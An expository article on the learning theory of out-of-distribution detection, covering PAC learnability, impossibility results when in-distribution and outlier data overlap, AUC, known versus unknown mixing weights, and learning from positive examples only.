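# Learnability of Out-of-Distribution Detection

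## What does it mean for out-of-distribution detection to be learnable?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a driving system may encounter road conditions absent from its training footage, or a medical-image classifier may receive scans from a hospital with different protocols. A model that flags such inputs can decline to classify them. Many detectors do this reasonably well on benchmarks, but guaranteeing few errors is harder. The theory of learnability is about whether, and for which kinds of data, such a guarantee is possible for an algorithm that trains only on in-distribution (ID) data.

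Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the first general treatment of this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended it to a second measure of performance in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Both papers contain impossibility theorems. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability and reached more favourable results. Much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from their different definitions.

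### A detector for cats and dogs

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs computes two scores for each photograph, f_cat and f_dog. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one. The cat's share is e^f_cat / (e^f_cat + e^f_dog). A simple detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, accepts the photograph if the larger share reaches a threshold λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. With two classes, λ has to lie between 1/2 and 1 because the larger share is always at least 1/2.

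When λ is 0.8, a cat with scores 2 and 0 passes because its largest share is 0.88. The detector flags a photograph of a horse if its scores are 0.4 and 0, since the largest share is then 0.60. If the horse's scores are 3 and 0, the largest share is 0.95 and it passes as a cat.

The training photographs do not show how often each of these happens. The developer can estimate the false-alarm rate by setting aside some photographs of cats and dogs and measuring what fraction the detector flags. Estimating the miss rate, the fraction of outliers that the detector accepts, would require photographs of horses or whatever else turns up in use. A detector that accepts every photograph has a false-alarm rate of zero, and an excellent detector might too. ID data alone cannot distinguish the two, so any guarantee about misses has to rest on assumptions about which outliers can occur.

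### Ordinary PAC learning

In supervised learning, the training data normally includes examples of both classes. The standard theory of supervised learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and which is defined here as in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). A hypothesis class is a set of candidate classifiers, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every input. The class is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given m(ε, δ) independent labeled examples, outputs a classifier with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same algorithm must do this for every ε, every δ and every distribution of the inputs, and the sample size m may depend only on ε and δ.

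This version assumes the realizable case, in which some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. Agnostic PAC learning drops that assumption and requires only that the output's error be within ε of the lowest error in the class. If the best classifier in the class errs on 20% of inputs, an agnostic learner succeeds if its output has an error of at most 20% plus ε.

A simple case shows where the sample size comes from. Let the inputs be real numbers, and let the class contain every rule that assigns 1 below some cut and 0 from the cut upwards. The algorithm picks any cut between the largest example with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. Its error can exceed ε only if no example falls in the interval of probability ε just below the true cut, or none falls in the matching interval just above. With m examples, each of these events has probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm),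 so ln(2/δ)/ε examples suffice. For ε = δ = 0.05, 74 examples are enough for any distribution.

The class of cuts is infinite, but it is learnable because its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. Cuts can give a single point either label, but given two points, no cut can label the left one 0 and the right one 1, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals, with 1 inside and 0 outside, can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points in a row 1, 0, 1, so their VC dimension is 2. A class of two-valued classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the same holds for agnostic learning. For VC dimension d, the necessary sample size grows roughly as d/ε in the realizable case and as d/ε² in the agnostic case.

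The argument about cuts used examples from both sides of the cut. If label 1 means ID and the learner sees only examples with that label, it can still place its cut at the largest one. This works well if every outlier lies further to the right. If outliers can also lie to the left of the ID data, or in gaps within it, the same rule accepts them, and the training set contains no sign of the failure.

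### Domains, risk and AUC

The theory of OOD detection makes such assumptions explicit. A domain is one possible pairing of an ID distribution with an OOD distribution, and a domain space is the set of domains on which the learner must succeed. For example, a domain space might contain only domains in which all outliers lie to the right of all ID inputs, while the largest domain space contains every possible domain. The learner can be designed for a particular domain space, but which domain in it is the actual one is unknown. Ordinary PAC learning places no restriction on the distribution, whereas the learnability of OOD detection depends mostly on the choice of domain space.

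At test time inputs arrive from a mixture. A fraction α, the mixing weight, comes from the OOD distribution and the rest from the ID distribution. For a detector h, the ID risk R_in(h) is its expected loss on ID inputs and the OOD risk R_out(h) its expected loss on outliers. If every error costs 1 and class labels play no role, these are the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. With class labels, R_in also counts a cat that the classifier labels as a dog. The combined risk is

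R_α(h) = (1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h).

Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, outliers are spread evenly from 8 to 12, and the detector accepts any input x ≤ 9. It flags the ID inputs between 9 and 10, so R_in = 0.1. It accepts the outliers between 8 and 9, a quarter of them, so R_out = 0.25. If one test input in five is an outlier, the combined risk is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.13. If half are outliers, it rises to 0.175.

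Many detectors produce a score and leave the threshold to the user. The usual measure for a score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random ID input above a random outlier, with ties counting one half. In the example, let the score be −x, so that smaller numbers look more in-distribution. The score can misrank a pair only if both inputs fall between 8 and 10, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It misranks half of those pairs, so the AUC is 0.95. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or α, which makes it convenient for comparing scores. But the detector can't flag anything without a threshold, and a high AUC doesn't help the user choose one from ID data.

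### Learnability when the mixing weight is unknown

Fang and colleagues carry the agnostic definition over to this setting. There are K ordinary classes, and all outliers share one extra label, K + 1. OOD detection is learnable in a domain space, for a given hypothesis class, if there is an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain in the space,

E[ R(A(S)) − inf R(h) ] ≤ ε(n).

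Here S is a sample of n labeled ID examples, R is the risk on the test mixture, and the infimum runs over the hypothesis class. The definition uses an average over samples, while PAC learning uses ε and δ, but the two are equivalent for bounded losses. If the average excess risk is at most ε·δ, then by Markov's inequality the excess reaches ε with probability at most δ. The definition for scores replaces the risk with the AUC and requires the shortfall from the best AUC in the class to shrink to zero.

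In these two papers, a domain includes its mixing weight α, which causes most of the difficulty. The training sample comes only from the ID distribution, so its distribution is the same whether outliers later make up 1% or 90% of the test inputs. Fang and colleagues therefore also define strong learnability, which requires the bound to hold for the combined risk at every α from 0 to 1. They prove that the two notions are equivalent in any domain space that contains each of its domains at every α below 1. The equivalence holds because the algorithm's output cannot vary with α, so if it is near the best for each weight separately, the same output is near the best for all of them. A limiting argument covers α = 1.

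At α = 0 only the ID risk counts, and at α = 1 only the OOD risk counts. A learner that does not know α must therefore bring both risks close to their minimum with a single detector. This is impossible in the interval example. When α is below 2/7, a detector that accepts x ≤ t does best with t = 10, where it raises no false alarms but misses half the outliers. When α is above 2/7, it does best with t = 8, where it catches every outlier but flags a fifth of the ID inputs.

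| Detector | Combined risk at α = 0.1 | Combined risk at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| accept x ≤ 8 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| accept x ≤ 9 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| accept x ≤ 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

No row comes close to the best value in both columns, and more ID data would not change that.

### A fixed weight, and sample sizes that depend on the domain

Garov and Chaudhuri instead define a domain as the pair of distributions without the weight. They fix α between 0 and 1 and give the learner its value. They also leave out class labels, so a hypothesis only separates ID from OOD.

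Knowing α matters less than one might expect in the realizable case, where some detector in the class has zero risk on each domain. If an algorithm can make the combined risk arbitrarily small at a known α, it can be run with a target of ε·min{α, 1 − α}. Since (1 − α)·R_in and α·R_out are each no larger than the combined risk, both R_in and R_out are then at most ε, and so is the combined risk at every other weight. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the target is 0.005. In the agnostic case, learnability with a known α no longer implies learnability with an unknown α. A learner given α = 0.1 in the interval example can aim for t = 10. Detection can therefore be learnable under the known-α definition even when ID data and outliers overlap, and such a result does not contradict an impossibility theorem for unknown α.

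Leaving out the class labels is harmless if the ID and OOD distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that the regions where they place their probability don't overlap. The learner can then detect OOD inputs first and classify the rest afterwards. If the supports overlap, this can fail. In an example from Garov and Chaudhuri, two equally likely classes and the outliers all have the same uniform distribution, and α is 0.4. A detector that ignores classes accepts every input because most inputs are ID. The classifier then guesses between two indistinguishable classes, and the total error is 0.7. Flagging every input would give an error of 0.6.

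The more important change concerns sample size. Detection is uniformly learnable if one function N(ε, δ) bounds the number of ID examples needed for every domain in the space. Fang and colleagues' definition is uniform because the same sequence ε(n) must apply to every domain. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if no such bound exists but the algorithm, which can draw any number of examples, stops with probability 1 and then outputs a detector that meets the requirement for ε and δ.

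To see the difference, suppose the inputs are serial numbers. Genuine numbers are drawn uniformly from an unknown set of k numbers, and outliers always fall outside that set. A detector that accepts only the numbers in its training sample never misses an outlier. Its false-alarm rate after n draws averages about e^(−n/k), so reaching 5% takes about 300 draws when k is 100 and three million when k is a million. No sample size is enough for every k, even with a better rule, because the learner cannot distinguish a genuine number it has not yet seen from an outlier. But the learner can find out when it has enough data. Since this detector never misses an outlier, the learner only has to measure the false-alarm rate on fresh genuine numbers and keep drawing until the rate is low enough, dividing the permitted failure probability δ among its successive checks. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a general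 proposition along these lines.

A non-uniform guarantee is less useful than a uniform one to a developer with a fixed dataset. The check may fail, and then the only advice is to collect more data, with no estimate of how much.

"Non-uniform" also has weaker meanings elsewhere in learning theory. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) studies learning from examples of one label, where the required sample size may depend on the target hypothesis. One example is the class of sets {1, 2, a, a+1, a+2, …} for a ≥ 3, which has VC dimension 1. A learner that must output a member of this class can learn it non-uniformly but not uniformly. If the sample contains only 1s and 2s, the learner still has to choose a value of a, and a value that is too small includes numbers outside the target set. The learner can raise its choice as the sample grows and will eventually pass the true value,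 but it cannot detect when it has done so. Garov and Chaudhuri's learner, by contrast, must determine when to stop. *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (2026) separates dependence on the target from dependence on the input distribution, and proves that the two can differ for problems with many labels.

### Existence, samples and computation

A problem can be learnable even if the class contains no good detector. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split a learner's error into approximation error, the lowest risk in the class, and estimation error, the learner's excess over it. Learnability requires only the estimation error to vanish. A class whose only detector accepts every input is learnable under every definition above, because the algorithm has nothing to choose, but that detector misses every outlier. In the interval example at α = 2/7, no detector of any kind has a combined risk below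 1/7, however much data there is. A proof of learnability is therefore grounds to expect good detection only when combined with realizability or some other reason to think the lowest risk is small.

Fang and colleagues count any mapping from samples to hypotheses as an algorithm, however long it takes to compute. Valiant's original definition of learnability required polynomial running time, and the difference matters in ordinary learning. Halfspaces, the classifiers that divide a space with a flat boundary, have finite VC dimension in any fixed number of dimensions, so they can be learned from enough samples under every distribution. But *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that efficient agnostic algorithms exist when the inputs are Gaussian, while the problem is computationally intractable for arbitrary distributions.

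### Neighbouring problems

Several older problems overlap with OOD detection. With a single ID class, it becomes one-class novelty detection, the setting closest to Garov and Chaudhuri's. With more than one, Fang and colleagues equate it with open-set recognition, in which a classifier must classify inputs from the classes it was trained on and detect inputs from any other class. Some related methods use unlabeled test data during training, which none of the definitions above allow.

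Classification with a reject option goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The classifier may decline an uncertain input, such as a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. That photograph is still in-distribution (ID), and the existing theory mainly studies how a rejection rule affects errors on ID data. If the classifier gives a sharp photograph of a horse, which is OOD, a score of 0.95 as a cat, the mistake adds to R_out but not to the ID error.

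## Why does detection fail when outliers can overlap in-distribution data?

In the earlier example, with ID inputs between 0 and 10 and outliers between 8 and 12, no single detector came close to the lowest combined risk at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, because inputs between 8 and 10 could be either ID or outliers. Fang and colleagues used such cases to derive a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy. It implies that no algorithm can learn OOD detection if every pairing of ID and OOD distributions is possible.

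### The linear condition

The linear condition requires that, for every domain and every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

inf R_α(h) = (1 − α)·inf R_in(h) + α·inf R_out(h).

Each infimum is over the hypothesis class. The left side is never smaller than the right, because the right side allows a different detector for each risk, while the left uses the same detector for both. The two sides are equal exactly when, for any tolerance, some detector in the class has ID and OOD risks that are both within that tolerance of their infima. To see why equality implies this, take a detector whose combined risk at α = 1/2 is within ε of the infimum. Half its excess ID risk plus half its excess OOD risk is then at most ε, so neither excess is above 2ε.

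The condition fails in the interval example because the right side is 0 for every α, while the left side is the smaller of 0.5α and 0.2(1 − α), which rises to a peak of 1/7 and then falls.

The condition is necessary because the algorithm's output cannot depend on α. Let a and b be the output's average ID risk and average OOD risk after n examples. Its average combined risk is (1 − α)a + αb, which is a straight line in α. If detection is learnable, these lines converge to the best combined risk as n grows. A limit of straight lines is also a straight line, so the best combined risk must be one. Fang and colleagues illustrated this in 2022 with a detector trained on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 examples. Its estimated risk was a straight line each time, but the best risk was not straight when the ID and OOD data overlapped.

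The linear condition is also sufficient for learnability when there is a single ID–OOD pair and α can take any value below 1. If the condition holds, then for each n there is a detector h_n whose ID and OOD risks are both within 2/n of their minima. An algorithm can ignore its n examples and output h_n, because the definition lets the algorithm depend on the domain space. Its excess risk is then at most 2/n at every α. This algorithm learns nothing from data, so the result only shows that an unknown α is the one remaining obstacle when both distributions are known. If several pairs are possible, the algorithm must also use the ID data to choose a detector, and the linear condition does not guarantee that it can.

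### Two points are enough

Suppose ID inputs are 1 or 2 with equal probability and every outlier is 2. Flagging 1 never helps, so consider a learner that always accepts 1 and accepts 2 with probability p. Its ID risk is (1 − p)/2 and its OOD risk is p.

At α = 0 the best detector accepts both points and makes no errors, so the learner's excess risk is (1 − p)/2. As α approaches 1, the best detector flags 2 and the learner's excess risk approaches p. The excess at α = 0 is above 1/3 when p is below 1/3, and the excess near α = 1 is above 1/3 when p is above 1/3, so the worst case is at least 1/3 for any p. More examples may change p but cannot lower this bound. Even a learner given both distributions exactly would fail, because the right decision about 2 depends on α.

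The number 1/3 is also the peak of the best combined risk, which is the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. The same holds whenever the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk are both zero. The learner's risk is a straight line in α that never drops below the best risk, so at least one end of the line is as high as the peak. The best risk is zero at both ends, so the learner's entire risk there is excess. For the same reason, the worst-case excess in the interval example is at least 1/7.

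### From one overlap to all domains

In the general result, two distributions overlap if their densities f_in and f_out, with respect to a common measure, are both positive on a set of positive measure. A shared point is not always enough. For example, if ID inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and every outlier is exactly 0.5, a detector that flags only 0.5 has zero risk, because an ID input equals 0.5 with probability zero.

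Fang and colleagues' overlap lemma applies when a domain's ID and OOD distributions overlap and the class can bring the ID and OOD risks each to zero, possibly with different detectors. Detection is then not learnable under risk in any domain space that contains this domain at every α below 1. The proof is short when every error has a loss of 1. At each input x, any detector adds at least the smaller of (1 − α)f_in(x) and αf_out(x) to the combined risk. Over the overlap, these contributions add up to a positive number for any α strictly between 0 and 1, but the linear condition would require the combined risk to come down to zero.

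The impossibility theorem for the space of all domains follows from this lemma and needs only two detectors in the class that disagree about whether some input x is ID. If every ID input and every outlier equals x, the detector that accepts x has no ID risk and the one that flags x has no OOD risk, so the lemma applies. The best combined risk is the smaller of α and 1 − α, which peaks at 1/2, so the worst-case excess is at least 1/2. Even a class of two detectors, one that accepts everything and one that flags everything, is therefore not learnable, although every finite class is learnable in ordinary PAC learning.

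The lemma also extends to practical detectors. Fang and colleagues prove a version for a single ID class and fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. The network may label inputs as ID or OOD directly, or a threshold may be applied to a score computed from its outputs. The theorem covers three scores: the largest softmax share, the same share after dividing the outputs by a constant called the temperature, and the energy score, T·ln(e^(f₁/T) + … + e^(f_l/T)) for outputs f₁ to f_l and temperature T. If even one possible domain has overlap and α can take any value below 1, no algorithm can learn detection under risk with these detectors. This is because a network with all weights set to zero can accept everything or flag everything, depending on its biases, so the minimum risks on ID and OOD data are both zero, and the same is true of a larger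 network.

### Why AUC does not avoid the problem

The AUC does not depend on α, so the argument above does not apply to it. If every outlier is known to be the point 2, a learner can rank 1 above 2 and get the best possible AUC at every α. The difficulty returns when the location of the outliers is unknown.

Suppose ID inputs are again 1 or 2 with equal probability, but the outliers may be all 1 or all 2. If they are all 2, the ranking that puts 1 first is right when the ID input is 1 and ties when it is 2, so its AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

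| Ranking | AUC, outliers at 1 | AUC, outliers at 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 above 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 tied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score's AUC, averaged over the two outlier distributions, is always 0.5 because an even mixture of them is the ID distribution, and no score can separate a distribution from itself. The training data look the same in both cases, so in at least one of them the learner's average AUC over training samples is 0.5 or less, which is at least 0.25 below the best, however many examples it has.

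The linear condition under AUC expresses this in general. For an ID distribution P, two possible OOD distributions Q and Q′, and any β from 0 up to but not including 1, it requires

β·sup AUC(r; P, Q) + (1 − β)·sup AUC(r; P, Q′) = sup AUC(r; P, βQ + (1 − β)Q′),

where each supremum runs over the scores r in the class. It is necessary because the AUC of a fixed score is linear in the OOD distribution and the learner's choice of score cannot depend on that distribution. In the example with β = 1/2, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.5.

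The corresponding impossibility theorem states that detection is not learnable under AUC over all domains if the class contains two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. The same construction works for ReLU networks and the scores listed above, provided that for every input, some score in the class ranks it below all other inputs. A discrete ID distribution is then enough to prove the result, as long as the outliers may all lie at either of two points where ID inputs also occur.

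### Every detector has a blind spot

A simpler argument applies to any fixed detector that flags a fraction f of ID inputs. If the outliers follow the ID distribution, the detector flags the same fraction of them, so it does no better than flagging inputs at random with probability f. If it uses a score, its AUC is 0.5. It does even worse if the outliers consist only of ID inputs that it accepts, because it misses all of them.

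This no-free-lunch argument is weaker than the impossibility theorems. A learner only has to match the best detector in its class, and when outliers follow the ID distribution, no detector can tell them from ID data. Learnability fails only when a better detector exists but the learner cannot identify it from the ID data, as when the outliers might be at 1 or at 2.

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) changes the target because no detector is universally best. Its ideal detector flags exactly the inputs outside the support of the ID distribution (the region where the ID density is positive). This target does not depend on α or on the outliers. However, in the two-point example the ideal detector accepts both points, so it misses every outlier. Seleznova and colleagues argue that an input is effectively ID only if the model can classify it correctly. That does not justify accepting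 an outlier with no correct ID label, such as a blurred horse that looks just like a blurred dog.

### If the mixing weight is known

The example where every outlier is at 2 becomes learnable under Garov and Chaudhuri's definition, which gives the learner α. But at α = 0.1, the best detector accepts both points and misses every outlier.

A learner that knows α can still fail if it does not know the outlier distribution. Suppose ID inputs are equally likely to be any of ten points, all outliers are at one of the ten, and α is 0.2. A detector that flags only the outlier point has a combined risk of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. A learner that does not know which point that is and flags a fraction f of the points has a risk of 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f), averaged over the ten possible locations. This average is at least 0.2, so for some location the learner's risk is at least 0.12 higher than the detector's. With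 enough points, the same construction works for any α strictly between 0 and 1. Learners can fail even when the supports are disjoint. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, for every learner and every known α, there is a domain with disjoint supports where the expected risk is at least α(1 − α).

### Several in-distribution classes

The overlap lemma assumes that the ID risk, R_in, can reach zero. R_in also counts misclassified ID inputs, so it cannot reach zero when ID classes overlap one another. Fang and colleagues therefore conjecture that detection with several ID classes is learnable in some special cases despite overlap with outliers.

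Whether detection fails depends partly on the loss assigned to each kind of error. Suppose two equally likely classes and the outliers all share the same distribution. If every error has a loss of 1, guessing a class gives the lowest ID risk, 0.5, but only flagging everything brings the OOD risk to zero. No detector can do both, so the linear condition fails. With the same loss, this conflict arises for any number of classes if the hypothesis class is unrestricted, because the best guess at an ID input's class is sometimes right, while flagging the input is always wrong.

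Now suppose that the loss for flagging an ID input is only 0.3, perhaps because a person can check it, while the loss for misclassifying it is still 1. Flagging everything then minimises both risks and the linear condition holds, so detection is learnable for this pair. That detector is useless, but a sensible one can also be optimal under the same losses. For example, if only blurred photographs could show a cat, a dog or an outlier, it is best to flag those and classify the rest.

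### What this means for near-OOD detection

In near-OOD tasks, the outliers resemble the ID data. A common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, as ID data and the similar CIFAR-100 as outliers. Fang and colleagues note that ID data and outliers may overlap in some of these tasks, and that their impossibility results may then apply. They leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

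Overlap requires inputs that could come from either distribution, such as a photograph of a distant animal that might be a dog or a wolf. Resemblance alone is not enough. Wolves can look much like dogs, but if every photograph clearly shows one or the other, a perfect detector exists. Overlap can also arise when a detector works on a network's features, if some dogs and some wolves have the same features.

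The unavoidable loss may be small even with overlap. Suppose 2% of ID inputs and 2% of outliers are ambiguous photographs with the same distribution, and everything else is separable. The best combined risk is then at most 0.01. A learner that knew both distributions could flag half of the ambiguous photographs at random and stay within one percentage point of the best risk. Detection is still not learnable when α is unknown, because that excess does not shrink to zero. The loss can be much larger when the outlier distribution is also unknown, and a good result on one benchmark's outliers does not rule this out.

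Garov and Chaudhuri also question whether all errors on overlapping inputs should count equally. A deterministic classifier gives identical inputs the same label whether they come from the ID or the OOD distribution, and an outlier deep inside a dense ID region, far from any class boundary, may be easy to classify. They suggest loss functions that account for an outlier's location, which could make some near-OOD problems easier than the current definition implies.

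## Which classes can be learned from in-distribution examples alone?

Suppose a factory machine runs normally as long as its temperature and pressure each stay within a certain range, and every fault pushes at least one of them out of range. The developer knows this but doesn't know the limits of the ranges, and has readings only from normal operation. A perfect detector exists. It accepts the readings inside a particular rectangle in the plane of temperature and pressure, and the learner must find that rectangle.

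More generally, each hypothesis in a class corresponds to the set of inputs it accepts. In realizable OOD detection with a single ID class, one of these sets is the true ID region, which contains all ID inputs and no outliers, while both distributions are otherwise arbitrary. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* notes that this amounts to learning from positive examples only, a problem that dates back to the 1980s. There, one distribution produces all inputs, the learner sees only those in an unknown target set, and mistakes inside and outside the set both count as errors. The mixing weight α is the share of inputs outside the target. Because the problem is realizable, it does not matter whether the learner knows α.

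### The closure algorithm

A cautious learner can accept only the inputs shared by all sets in the class that contain the whole sample. These inputs form the closure of the sample.

The closure algorithm never accepts an outlier. The true ID region contains every example, so it is one of the sets the algorithm intersects, and the closure lies inside it. Every outlier lies outside the ID region and so outside the closure.

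No rule can accept more inputs and keep this guarantee. If an input x is outside the closure, some set in the class contains the sample but not x, so x may be an outlier. Garov and Chaudhuri apply the same idea to domain spaces. Their procedure accepts an input only if no domain that could have produced the sample has outliers there.

The only remaining errors are false alarms on ID inputs outside the closure. For the machine, the closure is the smallest rectangle that contains all the readings, and a short argument bounds its false-alarm rate. Along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, mark a strip just wide enough to have ID probability ε/4. If all four strips contain an example, the smallest rectangle reaches into each of them, and the part of the true rectangle that it leaves out has probability at most ε. As in the earlier argument about cuts, m examples all miss a given strip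 with probability at most e^(−εm/4). The probability that at least one strip is empty is then at most 4e^(−εm/4), so

m ≥ (4/ε)·ln(4/δ)

examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 351 readings, whatever the ID distribution and wherever the outliers lie outside the rectangle.

With d measurements instead of two, the rectangle has 2d sides and the bound becomes (2d/ε)·ln(2d/δ). For 100 measurements, that is about 33,200 readings. The guarantee assumes that the normal region is a rectangle. If a high temperature is normal only at low pressure, the smallest rectangle may also accept readings where both are high, and no amount of normal data will correct this.

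### A test based on intersections

The closure algorithm does not work for every class. A learner that may output any set can learn a class from in-distribution examples alone, using the same sample size for every distribution, if and only if the finite intersections of sets in the class have finite VC dimension. Mihály Geréb-Graus gave an equivalent characterization in 1989, and it has since become a textbook exercise. Rectangles meet this condition because the intersection of two overlapping rectangles is another rectangle, so the VC dimension stays at 4.

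Finite VC dimension is sufficient because the closure contains the whole sample and belongs to a family of sets with finite VC dimension. Standard VC theory then bounds the probability that an in-distribution input falls outside the closure.

To see why this condition is necessary, suppose that finite intersections of sets in the class have infinite VC dimension. Then for every k there are k points such that, for each point, some set in the class contains all the others but not that one. This is because an intersection that leaves out exactly one of the points must involve a set that does so. Suppose all outliers are at one of these points, chosen at random, and ID inputs are uniformly distributed over the other k − 1. After n examples, the outlier could be at any point that has not yet appeared. A learner that accepts these points will probably accept the outlier, while one that flags them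 will flag many ID inputs. Averaged over the position of the outlier, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − n/(k − 1). For any n, this bound is close to 1 when k is large enough.

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) proves necessity differently. It turns a learner that uses only positive examples into an ordinary PAC learner for intersections of k sets, with the same sample size for every k. No such PAC learner can exist if the VC dimension of these intersections grows without limit as k increases. The paper also notes that the characterization still holds if positive examples are guaranteed to make up a minimum share of all inputs, so a guarantee that outliers are not too common does not make more classes learnable.

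### Half-planes fail

A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so they are easy to learn from examples of both labels. However, their intersections include all convex polygons. A convex polygon can contain any chosen subset of points on a circle and leave out the rest, however many points there are, so the intersections have infinite VC dimension.

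For example, place 1,001 points on a circle and make one of them the outlier. A straight line can separate that point from the rest, so some half-plane classifies every point correctly. But after 100 ID examples, the average false-alarm and miss rates of any learner add up to at least 0.9. The closure algorithm has no misses here, but its false-alarm rate is at least 90%. More data would eventually help because there are only 1,000 ID points. But it doesn't help the closure algorithm if ID inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole circle. The closure of a sample under half-planes is its convex hull, the smallest convex polygon around it. This polygon touches the circle only at the examples, so the algorithm flags practically every new ID input, however large the sample.

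Any class that includes all half-planes also fails, because adding sets to a class only adds intersections. This applies to neural networks with two or more inputs, since a single ReLU unit can represent any half-plane. Discs of unknown centre and radius also fail, because a disc can contain all but one of any number of points on a circle. The class of sets formed by removing a single point from the interval from 0 to 1 fails even though its VC dimension is only 1, because its intersections can leave out any finite set of points.

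Detectors that use a fixed score and learn only the threshold pass the test. Their accepted sets are nested, as with discs around a known centre, so the intersection of any two is the smaller one. The closure algorithm sets the threshold at the most extreme example, and ln(1/δ)/ε examples suffice, or 60 when ε = δ = 0.05. However, realizability is a strong assumption here, because it requires every outlier to have a more extreme score than every ID input.

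### From no misses to few misses

Learning theory began with a similar problem. Valiant's 1984 paper is known for introducing PAC learning, but as Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, its learner received only positive examples. The learner could also query whether particular inputs belonged to the target set, and its output could not include anything outside that set. Valiant defended the focus on positive examples by noting that it makes sense to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants, but perhaps not of non-elephants.

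In 1987, Balas Natarajan studied learners that cannot ask questions, must never accept a negative input and must output a member of the class. Such a learner can succeed only if the closure of every sample is in the class. Haim Shvaytser in 1990 and Jyrki Kivinen in 1995 dropped the requirement to output a member of the class. Geréb-Graus's characterization covers learners that may also accept a few negative inputs.

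This left open the case where the learner must output a member of the class but may accept a few negatives. Natarajan conjectured that the closure would still have to be in the class. Ben-David, Mansouri, Mehrotra and Zampetakis refuted this and gave the correct condition in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026).

### Detectors that must belong to the class

A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output any set. In ordinary PAC learning, both can learn the same classes. The distinction matters for OOD detection because Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability requires a proper learner.

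If a class contains only the sets {0, 1} and {0, 2}, and every ID input is 0, an improper learner can accept only 0 and make no errors. A proper learner must also accept either 1 or 2, and the sample doesn't show which is the outlier. Garov and Chaudhuri remark that the choice of hypothesis class does not affect learnability in the realizable case, as long as the problem stays realizable. Their proof only shows that a learnable problem stays learnable when the class grows to include all sets. This example shows that it can stop being learnable when the class shrinks.

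The counterexample to Natarajan's conjecture is the class that contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i ≥ 3. If a sample contains both 1 and 2 and nothing else, its closure is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. A proper learner can instead output {1, 2, i}, with i drawn at random from N possible values. It then accepts any particular outlier with probability at most 1/N, so its average miss rate is at most 0.1% when N is 1,000. If some i ≥ 3 appears in the sample, the ID region must be {1, 2, i}. If only 1s appear, the learner outputs {1}, which at worst flags inputs too rare to have appeared in a large sample.

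The general condition is uniform exterior separability. For every η > 0, there must be a number M such that every finite sample that fits some member of the class has a list of M members with two properties:

- Every member of the list contains the whole sample.
- Every point outside the closure lies in at most a fraction η of the list.

The list may contain repeats, and M may depend on η but not on the sample. A class is properly learnable from positive examples if and only if it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

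The condition is sufficient because the learner can choose a member of the list at random. Every outlier lies outside the closure, so the average miss rate is at most η wherever the outliers are. The false-alarm rate is also low for a large enough sample, because every member of the list contains the sample and the class has finite VC dimension.

The condition is necessary because any successful learner yields such a list. Take any finite set S that fits the class and a point x outside its closure. Some member of the class contains S but not x, so the ID inputs could be uniformly distributed over S with all outliers at x. The training data look the same for every such x, so the learner's output must, with high probability, contain S and exclude any given x. A list of typical outputs therefore has the two required properties. Because the VC dimension is finite, the list need not get longer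 as S grows.

The class consisting of {0, 1} and {0, 2} does not satisfy the condition, because 1 or 2 lies in at least half of the sets in any list. The sets {1, 2, a, a+1, a+2, …} from the discussion of non-uniform learnability do not satisfy it either, because for any list of them, a sufficiently large number lies in every set. An improper learner can still learn this class by outputting {1, 2} until a larger number appears.

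### Randomness, and why fitting the sample is not enough

Some classes are properly learnable only by a learner that makes random choices. One example is the class of sets {1, a} for a ≥ 2. If every ID input is 1, the sample is n copies of 1, so a deterministic learner always outputs the same {1, a}. If every outlier equals that a, the learner misses them all, although {1, a+1} would make no errors. A learner that chooses a at random from 1,024 values has an average miss rate below 0.1% and needs 10 random bits. In general, *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* proves that d + log(1/(εδ)) random bits are enough for a class of VC dimension d, up to logarithmic factors.

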